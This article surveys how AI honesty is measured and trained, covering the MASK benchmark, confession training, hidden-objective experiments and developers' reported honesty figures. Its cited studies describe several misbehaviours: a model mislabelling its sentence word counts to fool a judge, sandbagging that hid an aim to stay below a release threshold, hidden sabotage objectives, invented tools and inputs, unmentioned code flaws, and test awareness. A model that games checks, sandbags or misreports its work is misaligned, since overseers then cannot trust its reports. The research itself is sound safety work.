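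### Is the neutral answer what the model believes?

MASK's verdicts depend on the model's answers to neutral prompts, which can be stable for reasons other than belief. For example, if a model always gives the imitative falsehood that goldfish have a three-second memory, MASK treats this as its belief and counts repeating it under pressure as honest. That verdict is right if the model has learned nothing else about goldfish. But GPT-3 repeated myths under one prompt and avoided them under another, and a neutral prompt brings out only one of these tendencies.

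The neutral prompt also sets up a role. MASK begins it with "You are a helpful assistant", while the pressure prompt may describe a publicist. The model may be stating its belief as an assistant and then lying as a publicist, or it may be playing two characters who make different claims, with neither set of answers especially its own. Ren and colleagues reply, in part, that the publicist's false statement can deceive someone either way. This is a good reason to measure such statements, but it doesn't show that the assistant's answers express the model's beliefs.

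After each of GPT-4o's responses to a pressure prompt, they also asked a follow-up question designed to take the model out of its role and remove the pressure, and checked whether it then admitted that it had lied. Excluding evasive answers, its reports agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the verdicts don't depend on one way of asking. The agreement isn't independent evidence of a belief, however, because GPT-4o could produce the same reports by answering the factual question again and comparing the new answer with its earlier response.

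Activation probes could in principle provide independent evidence of what a model believes, and they sometimes disagree with its answers. Some models encode a right answer that they almost never give, even over many attempts. Suppose a probe indicates Ghent while all five neutral answers are Antwerp. Under MASK, a further answer of "Antwerp" would count as honest, but someone who trusts the probe might call all six answers lies. The probe may also be wrong about the belief, since unsupervised probes have been found to pick up the opinion of a character called Alice instead. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether to trust the probe or the answers.

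One reason to define belief by behaviour is that testers can apply the definition to any model, including those whose developers don't publish activations or reasoning. Ren and colleagues also argue that a belief should guide related answers, not just one. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital and give directions to Paris when a traveller wants to reach the capital. They cite evidence that models use stored facts in this way, and found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

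This defence works best for facts that affect many answers. MASK asks at most two related questions, far fewer than the demanding definition of belief would require, so a model could pass the checks and still contradict itself elsewhere. The behavioural evidence is enough to support the narrower claim that a model asserts one thing when asked neutrally and another when it has a reason to mislead. Whether that difference counts as a lie depends on how strictly one defines belief.

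### Rewarding a confession

MASK detects a contradiction from outside the model, but another approach is to train the model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties.

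A reward model then scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore be rewarded for confessing without losing the reward it got by cheating.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, which could fool a judge that is bad at counting. In the confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

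The reward model has no access to the truth about what happened. It scores the report on whether it is convincing and supported by evidence, so training rewards apparent honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect real honesty to result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the test, so that fooling the test earns more reward on average. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, admitting the trick and pointing to the relevant line of code should convince the judge more often, because a specific admission is easy to check.

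OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions against the same easily fooled judge, and the results support this argument. As the model learned to exploit the judge, the judge became worse at recognizing failed answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when a violation is hard to find. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original answer. If the judge would accept that denial 95% of the time and an honest admission 90% of the time (invented numbers), the reward would favour the denial. The reply accepts that confessions can still reveal misconduct that people would miss, if models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected.

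### What a confession leaves out

OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess only 4.4% of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model had violated its instructions in half of the cases, it would have left 8.8% of violations unconfessed.

Most of these failures occurred when the model hadn't noticed a mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. This is expected if the reports are honest, but it limits what confessions can do about hallucination. A model that believes Velden died in Antwerp can answer "Antwerp" and sincerely report that it answered correctly. If it guessed, an honest confession should mention the uncertainty. Confession training can therefore expose lies and known guesses, but not mistakes the model is unaware of.

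Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a failed objective instead of only expressing doubt. An exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers, but didn't say it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

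Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer their fixed set of questions honestly without revealing anything they didn't think to ask about. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. So a confession may not mention that a user's opinion changed the answer.

### Other ways to train honest reports

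Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. This made the models more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned about sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressured them not to. Training models to admit simple mistakes can therefore make them more likely to admit serious ones, at least in models that researchers have given hidden objectives.

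Training the same parameters for answers and admissions could make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays off while the model writes its main answer. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without changing the answers.

Admissions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained new models on the outputs of models with implanted faults, to test whether the new models would confess to those faults. A control model trained on a harmless model's outputs also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, which matched none of the implanted faults. The details of that confession depended largely on how the question was worded. An auditor therefore needs to know how often models without such faults falsely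 confess.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' admissions of failure are unstable under reinforcement learning, so a model that makes them may stop after further training. The study used a controlled setting and doesn't show how common the problem is in deployed models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule to prevent this. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, programming, and school mathematics.

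### How developers define and measure honesty

Developers have not always separated honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues criticize Anthropic's 2023 model card for defining its honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model provides accurate and factual information. A more knowledgeable model would do better on such tests without being more honest.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate results for factual hallucinations, false premises, MASK and "input hallucinations". *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a press article, explains these measures. The factual tests measure how often a model gives accurate information and how often it admits that it doesn't know. The false-premise test checks whether it tells users when they are wrong. Input hallucinations include inventing the contents of a file or claiming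 to have a tool that it lacks.

OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty and trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors among the ways to limit the harm that mistakes cause. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI introduced in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the document, including its defaults on honesty and factuality.

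All results in the table are the developers' own. The MASK and input figures for Mythos Preview come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card. The comparison for Opus 4.8 comes from the Indian Express article *Claude Opus 4.8 prioritises honesty over overconfidence, says Anthropic*.

| Developer and document | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, confessions, December 2025 | Violations that the model doesn't confess | 4.4% |
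| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | Not contradicting its stated belief under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% |
| The same | Not inventing inputs or tools | 84.8% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 announcement, May 2026 | Leaving flaws in its own code unmentioned | About a quarter of Opus 4.7's rate |
| Meta, Code World Model report, 2026 | Agreement with its own knowledge under pressure (MASK) | About 45% |

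These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different behaviour. Even two MASK scores may differ in whether they count evasions or include the model's reasoning. The Opus 4.8 result is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often either model leaves flaws unmentioned. Labels can also be wrong. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* points out that a chart in the Mythos Preview card gives the model the highest "dishonesty rate", 80.0%, although its title and context suggest that the chart shows honesty.

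The categories don't always separate lies from mistakes. If a model claims to have run code without any means of running it, Anthropic classes the claim as an input hallucination. The model might have represented its available tools incorrectly, or it might have represented them correctly and made the claim anyway. Only a further, neutrally worded question about its tools would help distinguish the two cases. The measures described in the article also don't test calibration directly, because they count how often a model admits ignorance without comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

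Newer models don't always score better on MASK. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Opus 4.6 (90.3%) and Sonnet 4.6 (89.1%) scored lower than earlier models, and Mythos Preview then recovered the loss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. It is a particular problem for MASK, whose pressure prompts only work as intended if the model treats the journalist and the museum as real.
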